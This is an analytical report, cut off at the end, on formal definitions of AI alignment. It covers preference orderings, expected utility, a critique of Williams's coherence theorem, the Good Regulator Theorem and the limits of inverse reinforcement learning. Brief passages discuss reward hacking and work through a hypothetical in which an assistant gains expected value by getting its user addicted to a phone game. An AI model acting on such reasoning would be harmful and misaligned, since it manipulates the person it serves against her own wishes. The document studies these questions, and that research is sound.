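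The new condition has consequences that he does not discuss. If both models are perfectly accurate, the first half requires the AI to find one thing at least as good as another whenever the human does, and the second half requires the reverse, so the two orderings must be identical. This excludes an AI that is indifferent to everything, but it also prevents the AI from having preferences where people have none, and allowing such preferences was one of his reasons for not requiring identical utility functions. Statement 3 has only the first half of the condition, so it is not quite the special case of Statement 5 that he takes it to be.

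Suppose instead that both models are wrong. The commuter ranks cycling first, the bus second and driving last. The assistant has the opposite ranking, but each wrongly models the other as agreeing. The assistant's ordering follows its model of her, and her ordering follows her model of the assistant. Both halves of Statement 5 therefore hold, and the assistant counts as aligned even though its ranking is the reverse of hers.

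The obvious repair is to require the models to be accurate, but the parties would have to communicate to establish that. Accuracy depends on how one party's model compares with the other's private thoughts, and on Worley's account neither party can see both. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) includes communication in its definition. A human, Alice, and a robot, Rob, jointly estimate a list of quantities, one for each task. They must agree to within a margin *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

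*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson on how many messages two agents need to exchange to reach approximate agreement. If they start with the same prior beliefs, the number is at most proportional to 1/(*δε*²), however many possible states the world has. For a margin *ε* of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure *δ*, 1/(*δε*²) is 2,000, and halving the margin quadruples it. The paper drops the assumption of shared priors, which it describes as unlikely even between two humans. An approximate standard is easier to meet than Statement 5, but someone must still supply the list of quantities to agree on.

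### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Even the strict version of Statement 1 covers only the options in its set. If those options are all certain outcomes, two agents can agree on every pair and still disagree about which risks to take. The explanation relies on the conditions for expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

In their framework, a lottery is any option that leads to each possible outcome with a known probability, and lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. There are finitely many outcomes, and a person has preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from them. The first two of the four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. The other two are:

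- Continuity: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* is at least as good as *B*, then for some probability *p* the person is indifferent between *B* and a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* with probability 1 − *p*.
- Independence: for any *C* and any *p* above 0, *B* is at least as good as *A* exactly when a *p* chance of *B* (otherwise *C*) is at least as good as a *p* chance of *A* (otherwise *C*).

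The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is Σ *p* × *u*, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so any other function that works has the form *cu* + *d*, with *c* greater than 0.

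In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson lists a fifth, "often forgotten" axiom, under which two lotteries with the same final probabilities are equally good however many stages of chance they involve. Writers more commonly build this into the definition of a lottery.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 10. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that the person finds some gamble between the best and the worst as good as having that outcome for certain. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of the best, the middle outcome gets 7.5. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single gamble between the best and the worst, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best. That chance is the lottery's expected utility divided by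 10.

Continuity matters for alignment because it rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even a tiny chance of it is never worth taking. Some people want to treat the loss of a life this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car.

### The same ranking with different gambles

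Suppose the commuter has a job interview. The worst outcome is missing it, the middle one is arriving just in time by bus, and the best is arriving early by a shortcut. For these outcomes, in that order, her utilities are 0, 9 and 10, and her assistant's are 0, 1 and 10. Both rank the three outcomes the same way, so the assistant satisfies Statement 1 and the strict version.

The bus is certain to be on time, while the short cut has an even chance of getting her there early or making her miss the interview. The short cut's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for both her and the assistant. She takes the bus because she gives it a utility of 9, but the assistant gives it only 1 and sends her down the short cut. They will disagree whenever the short cut's chance of getting her there early is between 10 and 90 per cent.

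Such disagreements can arise without extreme numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for being dry but encumbered, and 10 for being dry and free, carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

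The natural fix is to include lotteries among the options, so that the AI must also share the human's strict preferences between gambles. This works for the interview, but it prevents the AI from having preferences of its own. Suppose the assistant has exactly the commuter's utilities, plus a bonus of 0.1 if its files are stored in Dublin rather than Oslo, which doesn't matter to her. When outcomes are certain, it never reverses her preferences, because the smallest gap between her three outcomes is 1. But suppose it must choose between Oslo with a 50 per cent chance of her best outcome (otherwise the worst) and Dublin with a 49.5 per cent chance. Her expected utilities are 5 and 4.95, so she prefers the first. The assistant's are 5 and 5.05, so it chooses the second. With a smaller bonus, the same reversal occurs if the difference in the chances is small enough.

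Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may follow any policy (a rule for choosing actions), including policies that act at random, then a non-constant proxy reward and a non-constant true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. With a finite set of policies, there are always some unhackable pairs of non-constant rewards that rank the policies differently. A designer who wants the AI to have harmless preferences of its own must therefore restrict the policies it can follow or tolerate some small conflicts.

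Developers face a version of this problem even when nobody is gambling, because a language model answers many different prompts and improving some answers can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only comparisons of which answer is better can always find the model the developer most prefers. In the paper's example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, a benefit worth 100, while another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall.

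Standard methods try to recover the strength of a preference from how often raters choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will reject an answer with a spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies make fixing either look equally important. They asked five raters how much they would pay for the better answer, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone, so the amounts contained information that the comparisons lacked. But the raters were not spending real money, and the proof that such data identify the best model assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same.

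### A target that can be checked

*Formal Alignment*, a developing series of posts, aims to define alignment precisely enough for mathematicians to verify whether a proposed method would achieve it, which is the usual reason for wanting such a definition. Once we have both orderings, the check is mechanical. For 1,000 certain outcomes, we compare 499,500 pairs. If both agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree on the best and worst outcomes, we need only rescale both utility functions to run from 0 to 10 and compare the agents' utilities for the remaining 998 outcomes. For the interview, we compare only one utility, which is 9 for the commuter and 1 for the assistant.

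Precision also makes mistakes easier to find. Statement 1 counts an indifferent machine as aligned, and the proof takes two lines. "AI should want what we want" is too vague for anyone to prove that it makes the same mistake.

The definition does not supply the orderings. A trained network doesn't come with a list of its preferences, so someone has to infer them from its behaviour or internal workings. Inferring the human ordering from what people do raises its own problems. Worley lists constructing humanity's ordering as a neglected area of research.

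A formal definition also does not have to use an ordering. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) defines alignment using a "verifier", a function that gives each possible sequence of events a 1 if it is aligned with human interests and a 0 if it is not. In the strictest version, a training objective is aligned if no optimal way of pursuing it leads to a catastrophic result. The assistant's designers would not need to know whether the commuter prefers cycling to the bus, only which mornings would be unacceptable to her. The best morning and a barely tolerable one would get the same mark, but the definition shows that a precise target does not require an ordering. A verifier is still incomplete in the same way as Worley's definition, because someone has to decide which sequences get a 1.

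## A proof that alignment needs a functional model of intelligence

Worley's definition of alignment compares a system's goals with a person's and leaves open how the system works inside, whereas Williams argues that alignment depends on the system's internal structure. In *The Recursive Coherence Principle*, he tries to prove that a system made of several reasoning parts must contain his Functional Model of Intelligence (FMI), or its ideas will lose their meaning as it grows. He argues that a system whose ideas lose their meaning cannot stay aligned, so the theorem is the main support for his claim that alignment requires the FMI.

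### Concepts, coherence and the ten functions

Williams describes thinking as movement through a "conceptual space", a network in which each node is a concept and each edge is a reversible reasoning step. A concept gets its meaning from its position in the network, not from a list of attributes. The space also has a fitness function, which scores steps by criteria such as usefulness or consistency with earlier beliefs.

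A chain of steps loses semantic coherence if a concept loses its connection to the rest of the network, if a step makes later steps impossible to interpret, or if the chain contradicts itself. A false story can still be coherent in this sense.

The FMI's internal functions keep the chain coherent. Evaluation judges whether a step improves or damages coherence. Modelling builds and updates the system's representations, and stability preserves sound ones. Adaptation changes faulty steps, decomposition breaks a faulty chain into smaller pieces, and bridging links separate parts of the network. The external functions, which handle memory and reasoning, move the system through the space but do not check where it is going. For example, a phone assistant's fast reasoning might jump from "rain" to "take the bus". Evaluation would detect the clash with "the buses are on strike", decomposition would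 find the faulty step, and adaptation would replace it.

### The theorem and its proof

An automorphism of a space is a rearrangement of its concepts that can be undone and that leaves the pattern of connections unchanged. Williams considers a system made of several subsystems. Each has its own conceptual space, and its reasoning steps are automorphisms of that space. His theorem is that the whole system can preserve coherence if and only if three things exist:

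- a shared conceptual space *C*;
- an embedding *γ* for each subsystem, which places its concepts in *C* without merging any of them or breaking their connections;
- an FMI on *C*, made up of the six internal functions, a rule for combining them, and a test *χ* that gives each automorphism of *C* a 1 if it is coherent and a 0 if it is not.

The proof of necessity has four parts. First, the system needs a shared space, because one subsystem's output is not a possible input for another, so steps from different subsystems cannot form a chain. Second, each subsystem's concepts must enter that space through an embedding *γ*. A subsystem's step *T* then becomes *γTγ*⁻¹, which translates back into the subsystem's own concepts, takes the step, and translates the result into the shared space.

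Third, Williams argues that a system able to form chains may still form incoherent ones, so it needs the test *χ*. The test must work on chains of any length and belong to the system, not to an outside supervisor. Fourth, a system that repairs its reasoning needs a minimal set of operations from which it can build every coherent transformation. He says the six functions are such a set and concludes that the system must contain the FMI.

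To prove sufficiency, he assumes that all three things exist. Every subsystem's steps then carry over into *C*, chains of automorphisms are themselves automorphisms, *χ* can test them, and the six functions can repair any that fail. He concludes that the system "necessarily preserves semantic coherence". But the argument establishes only that the system can find and repair its mistakes, because nothing in it guarantees that the system will run the test or make the repairs.

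The checks of the theorem in the next five subsections are original to this report, not taken from published criticism.

### A shared space always exists

Suppose the phone assistant has two parts. Its weather part has two connected concepts, *wet* and *dry*, and one reasoning step, which swaps them when the forecast changes. Its diary part has the connected concepts *busy* and *free* and a step that swaps those. As Williams says, the two steps cannot form a chain at first, because the diary step does not accept *wet* or *dry* as input.

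We can get a shared space by putting all four concepts in one list and having each step change only its own part's concepts. Mathematicians call this the disjoint union.

| Concept | After the weather step | After the diary step | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wet | dry | wet | dry |
| dry | wet | dry | wet |
| busy | busy | free | free |
| free | free | busy | busy |

The steps now form chains, no concepts have merged, and the connections wet–dry and busy–free are intact. The same construction works for any number of spaces of any size. The first two steps of the proof are therefore correct, but every system, including the most confused one, meets the condition they establish, so that condition cannot explain why some systems fail.

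Williams could reply that a list is not a shared understanding. He wants a space that relates the concepts to one another, so that the assistant can work out that a wet morning is worse when the diary is busy. That demand is reasonable, but his conditions do not include it and make it hard to meet. Suppose we add a single connection between *wet* and *busy*. Swapping *wet* and *dry* would turn it into a connection between *dry* and *busy*, which does not exist. The weather step is then no longer an automorphism, however we extend it to the other two concepts. The second step of the proof requires every subsystem's steps to remain automorphisms in the shared space, so it rules out this useful connection.

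### The coherence test has nothing to reject

Williams defines the test *χ* only on automorphisms, which by definition preserve the structure of the space. The four concepts in the assistant's list can be rearranged in 24 ways, of which only eight keep both the wet–dry and busy–free connections. *χ* applies only to those eight, so if coherence means preserving structure, *χ* always returns 1.

This also removes the reason for having a test. The third step of the proof assumes that a chain of sound steps can go wrong, as a message does when it passes through many people. But a chain of automorphisms of any length is an automorphism, so under these definitions the drift that worries Williams cannot happen.

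The best reply is that meaning involves more than the pattern of connections. Williams's description of *χ* supports this, because it mentions "semantic mapping integrity" as well as structure. One of the eight rearrangements swaps *wet* with *busy* and *dry* with *free*. A good test would reject it because it confuses the weather with the diary, even though it keeps every connection. But Williams does not define semantic mapping integrity, and without a definition nobody can prove that the system needs the FMI to check it.

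Adding more relations to the network creates a different problem. An automorphism can move a concept only to a position with the same pattern of connections. If a concept's meaning is its position, and no two concepts mean the same thing, then no two positions are alike, so the only coherent step leaves every concept where it is. Ordinary generalisation is also impossible, because going from both "dog" and "whale" to "mammal" merges two concepts, and an automorphism must be reversible. To describe real reasoning, the theory would need steps that preserve some relations and change others. Someone would then have to define which relations matter, and the proof would have to start again from that definition.

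Williams also assumes that *χ* is decidable, which means that some procedure always finishes and gives the right answer. This holds for a finite space, where a table can list every answer, but not for programs in general. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem and conclude that no procedure can test arbitrary AI models for alignment. They also describe how to avoid this problem by building systems only from operations already proven to be aligned. Williams could restrict his reasoning steps in a similar way, but the guarantee would then come from the system's construction, and the system might not need to monitor itself.

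### From "only known" to "required"

At the end of the third step, Williams writes that *χ* "is only known to be implemented by" an FMI. At the end of the fourth, he says that coherence can only be preserved if the system contains an FMI. The second statement does not follow from the first, because something not yet known might also implement *χ*.

The phone assistant is a counterexample to the proof's fourth step. The assistant's own two steps can produce only four results: swap the weather, swap the diary, swap both, or swap neither. All four preserve the structure, so the assistant is coherent in the formal sense, although it never evaluates, models or repairs anything.

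The assistant does have an FMI in the mathematical sense, but this doesn't support Williams's conclusion. The formal definition requires only six reversible functions that generate the coherent transformations, together with a test. We could label the weather step "evaluation", label the exchange of the two pairs "modelling", let the other four functions do nothing, and let *χ* always return 1. Those two operations generate all eight automorphisms, so the assistant meets the definition whether or not it has the abilities that the labels name. If we read the definition as requiring those abilities, the assistant is a counterexample, because it is coherent without them.

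He cites *The Functional Threshold of Intelligence*, which his reference list describes as an unpublished manuscript, for the claim that the six functions are minimal and sufficient. He also relies on unpublished work for the claim that only the FMI can compute *χ*. He plans to study whether any other architecture could satisfy the principle, so he treats that question as open even though the theorem requires an answer.

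Williams compares the FMI with the Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, and the comparison suggests a better defence. Nobody has proved that Turing machines capture everything we would call computation, but most computer scientists believe it, partly because several people defined computation in very different ways and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. If independent researchers tried to list the functions that keep reasoning coherent and repeatedly arrived at the same six, that would be evidence for the FMI, though not a proof.

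### Whether six is the right number

The fourth step treats the six functions as a minimal set from which a system can build every coherent transformation. The size of such a set depends on the space. For a finite space with no connections to preserve, two operations are enough, however many concepts it has. One swaps the first two concepts in a list, and the other moves every concept along one place, with the last going to the front. A system can swap the second and third concepts by shifting the list until they are in the first two places, swapping them, and shifting back. It can swap any two neighbours this way, and enough swaps of neighbours will put a list in any order.

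Six functions can also be too few. Suppose the assistant keeps track of seven yes-or-no questions, each with its own pattern of connections, so that no step can swap one question for another. It can reverse any combination of the seven answers, which gives 2⁷ = 128 transformations. Reversing an answer twice restores it, and the order of the reversals makes no difference, so any six functions can generate at most 2⁶ = 64 of these transformations.

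Williams would probably say that the functions are kinds of work, so counting generators is irrelevant. That reading fits his descriptions better. Evaluation, for instance, assesses a reasoning step, whereas the proof needs it to rearrange concepts. But if the functions are kinds of work, a proof that they are minimal must show that none of the six can be replaced by the other five. This is not obvious, since a system might bridge two bodies of concepts by modelling one in terms of the other and adapting the model when it fails.

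Williams also divides intelligence differently in his other work. *A Model for Artificial General Intelligence* lists eight cognitive units and nine adaptive "life processes", including homeostasis, reproduction and cooperation. Four of the units roughly match the FMI's external functions, since they store information, recall it, detect patterns (for intuition) and detect sequences (for step-by-step reasoning). The FMI's six internal functions do not match the nine life processes. Revising such a list is common in science and may improve it, but a proof of minimality would have ruled out the alternatives.

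The Recursive Coherence Principle's main historical example does not fit the theorem well either. Williams says that human intelligence emerged when our ancestors acquired "valuation", the ability to reduce complicated ideas to a single value and so compare things from unrelated areas of life. He calls this a zeroth-order FMI. But valuation merges any two ideas that get the same value, and the theorem's embeddings must never merge concepts. Giving every idea a number also produces a complete and transitive ranking. Valuation therefore resembles a utility function, although Williams rejects fixed utility axioms for capturing human values.

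### The theorem contains no human preferences

The theorem refers to spaces, maps, a test and six functions, and none of its conditions involves people or what they want. The fitness function could include human goals, but the theorem does not use it, so reversing every score in it would not change the proof. A phone assistant that used a perfectly stable idea of punctuality to make the commuter late every morning would satisfy the theorem as well as a helpful one.

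Williams can accept this. He says that coherence makes alignment "structurally possible", and a harmful but coherent system refutes only the claim that coherence is sufficient for alignment. The harmful assistant does not affect either of the two premises he needs for the architecture claim, which are that every reliably aligned system is coherent and that every coherent system has the FMI.

The theorem does not prove the first link, which still needs an argument. Williams reasons that a system which loses track of what its concepts mean will also lose track of its goals. This is plausible for a system that acts on its own for long periods, but less plausible for one that stops when it gets confused. For example, an assistant that asks the commuter before booking a table might contradict itself about which restaurants are good and still never do anything she would object to.

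### The companion proof

Williams's other proof is in *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model*, posted on the open research repository Zenodo. According to the abstract, he uses first-order model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sentences are true in which mathematical structures. He treats each AI system as a structure that gives meaning to a language about reasoning functions and coherence. He then defines a condition, *φ*, for staying coherent when faced with novelty, and concludes that only systems with all six internal functions can satisfy it.

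The abstract presents *φ* as a requirement for sustained alignment. Here too, the link between coherence and alignment comes from a definition, and the strength of the result depends on what *φ* contains. If its sentences mention the six functions, the conclusion follows almost automatically, because a sentence such as "the bridging function connects every pair of concepts" cannot be true of a system without a bridging function. But if *φ* describes only the results a system must achieve, a proof that no system without the six functions could achieve them would be a real discovery.

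In model theory, two structures with the same pattern make exactly the same sentences true, whatever their elements are. A formal condition on the pattern of a system's reasoning therefore cannot ensure that its concept of "helping" refers to helping.

### A weaker claim about new concepts

These objections leave a more modest idea standing. A system that meets new concepts needs some way to check its interpretation of its goals.

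Suppose the commuter tells her assistant to get her to work on time, and her employer then introduces working from home. "At work" could now mean being in the office or being logged in. Both readings fit every morning on record, so the assistant can't tell which one she means, however much past data it has. If it guesses, with an even chance of being right each time, the probability that it interprets ten such changes correctly is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This is the sensible part of Williams's claim that systems without the right structure must eventually fail.

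Even an imperfect check improves the odds. If it catches nine out of ten wrong guesses, the assistant handles each change correctly 95 per cent of the time and all ten changes correctly about 60 per cent of the time. To check its guesses, the assistant could ask the commuter, refuse to act in unfamiliar situations, or submit its plans to a second system. Some of these checks are external, which Williams rules out in his third step without showing that they cannot work. He might reply that an outside supervisor cannot help if neither the system nor the supervisor notices that a concept has changed. That is a good reason to want a system that can recognise unfamiliar situations, but it does not show that the system needs six specific functions.

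Williams's fallback claim, made to LessWrong readers, is that even if his list of functions is incomplete, alignment in novel situations still requires some complete functional model of intelligence. This is stronger than the modest idea because it rules out relying on a rule such as "ask when unsure", which is not a complete model of intelligence. The proof does not show that such a rule must fail.

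### Case studies and proposed tests

Williams offers two case studies as empirical support. In the first, decision-makers in international development repeatedly rejected a proposal projected to have 750 times as much impact per dollar as the alternatives. He says that politics, disputed data and conflicting values could not explain the rejections. He attributes them to the institutions' lack of evaluation, modelling and stability functions, and reports that restoring these functions led to a partial recovery. In the second, more information made polarisation worse in a simulation and diagnostic model of political debate. He attributes this to a missing bridging function between people who reason intuitively and people who reason deliberately.

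The figure of 750 is a projection, and the paper does not report the evidence that ruled out the other explanations. It also does not describe how to tell whether an institution has an evaluation function before seeing what the institution decides. If a bad decision is the evidence that the function is missing, the missing function cannot explain the decision. A stronger study would have independent raters score many institutions on the six functions, then test whether the scores predicted later failures. Both cases also concern groups of people, so they would be indirect evidence about AI even if the diagnoses were right.

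In 2025, Williams asked readers of LessWrong to have GPT-4 or a similar language model run three simulations. The first would remove functions such as memory and modelling from simulated agents to see whether they collapsed. The second would test whether societies without a shared model of intelligence drift towards centralised control and collapse. The third would test whether institutions filter out sound but unfamiliar ideas. The outcome of a simulation depends on the rules its author writes, so an agent designed to need six functions will fail when one is removed. To learn about real systems, researchers would have to disable a component in a working system and compare the damage with a prediction made beforehand.

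About four months later, the post had one point and no comments, according to Williams's LessWrong profile. When a reader asked him for a testable mechanism in an earlier discussion, he offered to send an algorithm and some case studies privately. He also argued that demanding specific, mathematical arguments might shut out other ways of finding the truth. Another reader praised the theory and compared it to formal verification, in which engineers prove that software meets its specification. Moderators rejected one of Williams's other posts as too difficult to evaluate.

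None of this is evidence about whether the theorem is true. Williams suggests that his theory would pass its test if readers dismissed the simulations without analysing them, but that would not be evidence either, because people ignore both true and false theories. Both proofs are preprints, which do not require peer review, but this does not determine whether the theorem is true.

### The good regulator theorem

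Williams also relies on the Good Regulator Theorem to argue that an aligned AI needs a functional model of intelligence. The theorem, which Conant and Ashby proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), is much narrower than the paper's title suggests.

In their set-up, the outcome *Z* depends only on the system's state *S* and the regulator's action *R*. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. Heating on cold days, cooling on hot days and doing nothing on mild days always gives 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, as low as possible. Here the entropy is zero because the outcome never varies.

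Now suppose the controller tosses a coin on cold days and leaves the heating off half the time, which gives 10 degrees. The room is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 10 degrees with probability 1/6, so the entropy rises to about 0.65 bits. The controller can always lower the entropy by shifting probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. A regulator that makes the entropy as low as possible therefore never lets chance affect the outcome in a given state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same result, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators takes one action in each state, so its actions are a function of the system's state. The theorem proves only that, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

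A model in this sense need not contain any information about what it models. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the best regulator does nothing in every state. "Always do nothing" is a function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. Conant and Ashby wrote that a model could be defined in so many ways that one could make almost any claim and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they believed their definition picked out a case worth stating.

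A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagined a regulator that lets the streets fill with garbage because that outcome is easier to guarantee than clean streets. Wentworth replied that one can choose an outcome variable whose entropy is higher when people are worse off, so that minimising entropy maximises utility. He agreed that the original proof does not cover this construction.

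The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that measures the outside temperature, but a commenter objected that ordinary thermostats measure the room's temperature, which is the outcome. Conant and Ashby said that their proof also covers this kind of feedback, but Wentworth considers the result trivial in that case. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

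Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prompted by artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They proved that whenever an agent can regulate something, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) explains, the model is part of the observer's interpretation and need not be a representation inside the agent. Virgo and colleagues add that the model may be trivial.

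None of these versions proves Williams's claim that alignment needs a functional model of intelligence. Suppose the state is what the commuter wants this morning, either to cycle or to take the bus. An assistant that reads her wish perfectly and follows a two-row table, with one row for each wish, is a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense. But the table contains nothing about how she forms her wishes, let alone a functional model of her intelligence.

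A later result comes closer to his idea. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, quoted in a comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that agents able to adapt when their circumstances change must have learned a causal model of their environment. The commuter is part of her assistant's environment. To keep serving her well after she moves house or has a child, the assistant may need to know what causes her wishes to change, for example that rain makes her prefer the bus. This supports the view that an aligned system needs some model of the people it serves, but it does not show that the system must run Williams's six functions. It also does not support the theory claim, because the agent can learn the model without a designer writing one down.

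## Why learning preferences needs a model of the person

Even an assistant with a good causal model of its surroundings has to work out what the commuter wants, and often it can observe only what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning engineers choose the reward function, but here an observer tries to infer it from behaviour, much as an economist infers people's preferences from what they buy.

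### From behaviour back to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell considered an agent that always acts optimally. In each state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, which leads to state *s′* with probability *P(s′ | s, a)*. A reward *t* steps away counts for *γᵗ* of its value, where the discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. *V(s)* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards.

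Suppose the agent takes the same action, *a₁*, in every state, and rewards depend only on the state. Its choice then affects only where it goes next. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for this behaviour to be optimal, which is that for every state *s* and every action *a*,

Σ *P(s′ | s, a₁)* × *V(s′)* ≥ Σ *P(s′ | s, a)* × *V(s′)*.

If every reward is zero, *V* is zero everywhere, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds for any behaviour. An agent that receives zero reward for every action has no reason to act differently, so zero reward explains always cycling as well as it explains always driving.

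Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. In their method, the observer picks the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a useful reward function should clearly separate desired from undesired behaviour.

People don't always act optimally, so many later methods assume Boltzmann rationality, in which a person usually takes the better action but sometimes slips. The probability of action *a* is

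*e*^(*βQ(a)*) / Σ *e*^(*βQ(b)*), with the sum running over every available action *b*.

*Q(a)* is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes *a* and acts optimally afterwards, and *β* measures how consistent she is. Suppose the commuter drives four mornings in five and cycles on the fifth. She drives four times as often as she cycles, so *β* × (*Q*(drive) − *Q*(cycle)) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the observer sets *β* to 1, the observer concludes that driving is worth about 1.39 more to her than cycling.

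This model allows for random mistakes but assumes they are less common than the right choice. If she wants to cycle but oversleeps four days in five, the observer infers the opposite preference and becomes more confident every week.

### One choice with three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without any assumption about how the person reasons. Their observer had perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy *π*, which is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy, so *p* and *R* together explain her behaviour if *p(R)* = *π*.

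They prove that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p(R)* = *π*. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns *π*. Behaviour therefore restricts which pairs of planner and reward function are possible, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

Take a woman who chooses cake over salad in the canteen every day.

| Her planner | Reward from cake | Reward from salad | Her choice | What a helper should serve |
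| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Cake | Salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Any number | Any number | Cake | Impossible to say |

Observing more lunches will not show which explanation is right, because they predict the same choice at every lunch. An observer can explain a lifetime of her choices in the same ways. The observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and treat her as perfectly rational. Or the observer can flip the sign of every reward and treat her as always choosing the lowest one.

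A helper that guesses a person's preferences wrong can do her a lot of harm. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the helper always serves cake. If she gets −1 from cake and 1 from salad, she loses 2 at every meal, the largest possible loss. Choosing between them by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

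The ambiguity also gives a system a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a commuter's ordinary mornings are worth 10 to her, and her assistant could get her addicted to a phone game. If she then played all day, she might be rationally pursuing a new taste, or the assistant might have overridden her old wishes, which remain unchanged. Suppose the assistant assigns only a 5 per cent probability to the first explanation, but values her playing at 300 if it is true, because the game is so easy to supply, and at 0 if the second is true. The expected value of addicting her is 0.05 × 300 = 15, which is more than the 10 from her ordinary mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can happen whenever the new taste is easy enough to satisfy.

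Nobody seriously believes that the woman in the canteen hates cake, but that judgment rests on a belief about her planner, namely that people usually take what they like. The observer needs some such belief to infer her preferences and cannot get it from the record of her lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be.

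### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face the same difficulty with any finite set of data, and they usually respond with Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the razor does not rule out a planner that always picks the worse option, even though such a planner sounds contrived. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program for the planner and reward function together.

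Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy, meaning everything she would do, is 1,000,000 bits long. Any pair of a planner and a reward that explains her behaviour also yields her policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. If that step takes 100 bits, the pair must be at least 999,900 bits long. A useless pair, with zero reward and a planner that ignores reward, needs only the program for her policy and a short instruction to return it, perhaps 1,000,100 bits in total. A sensible pair can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the useless one.

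A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would nearly solve the problem.

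Their other argument does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner *p* and a reward *R* explain someone's behaviour, then so do the reversed planner and −*R*. Reversing both makes the program barely longer, just as an instruction to find the smallest number is about as long as one to find the largest. Simplicity therefore gives no reliable reason to prefer a person's true reward to its opposite.

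Both arguments assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like these are short. In a language designed to favor it, the true explanation could be the shortest program. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine in the same way. If an observer weights explanations by 2^(−*K*), as Legg and Hutter weight environments, an explanation only ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable, but the shorter explanation need not be the true one.

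Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the explanation that ignores reward does just as well if the measure also counts running time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three standard explanations, but someone could build new ones by using one of the three in half of all situations and another in the rest.

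### What stays hidden when the model is right

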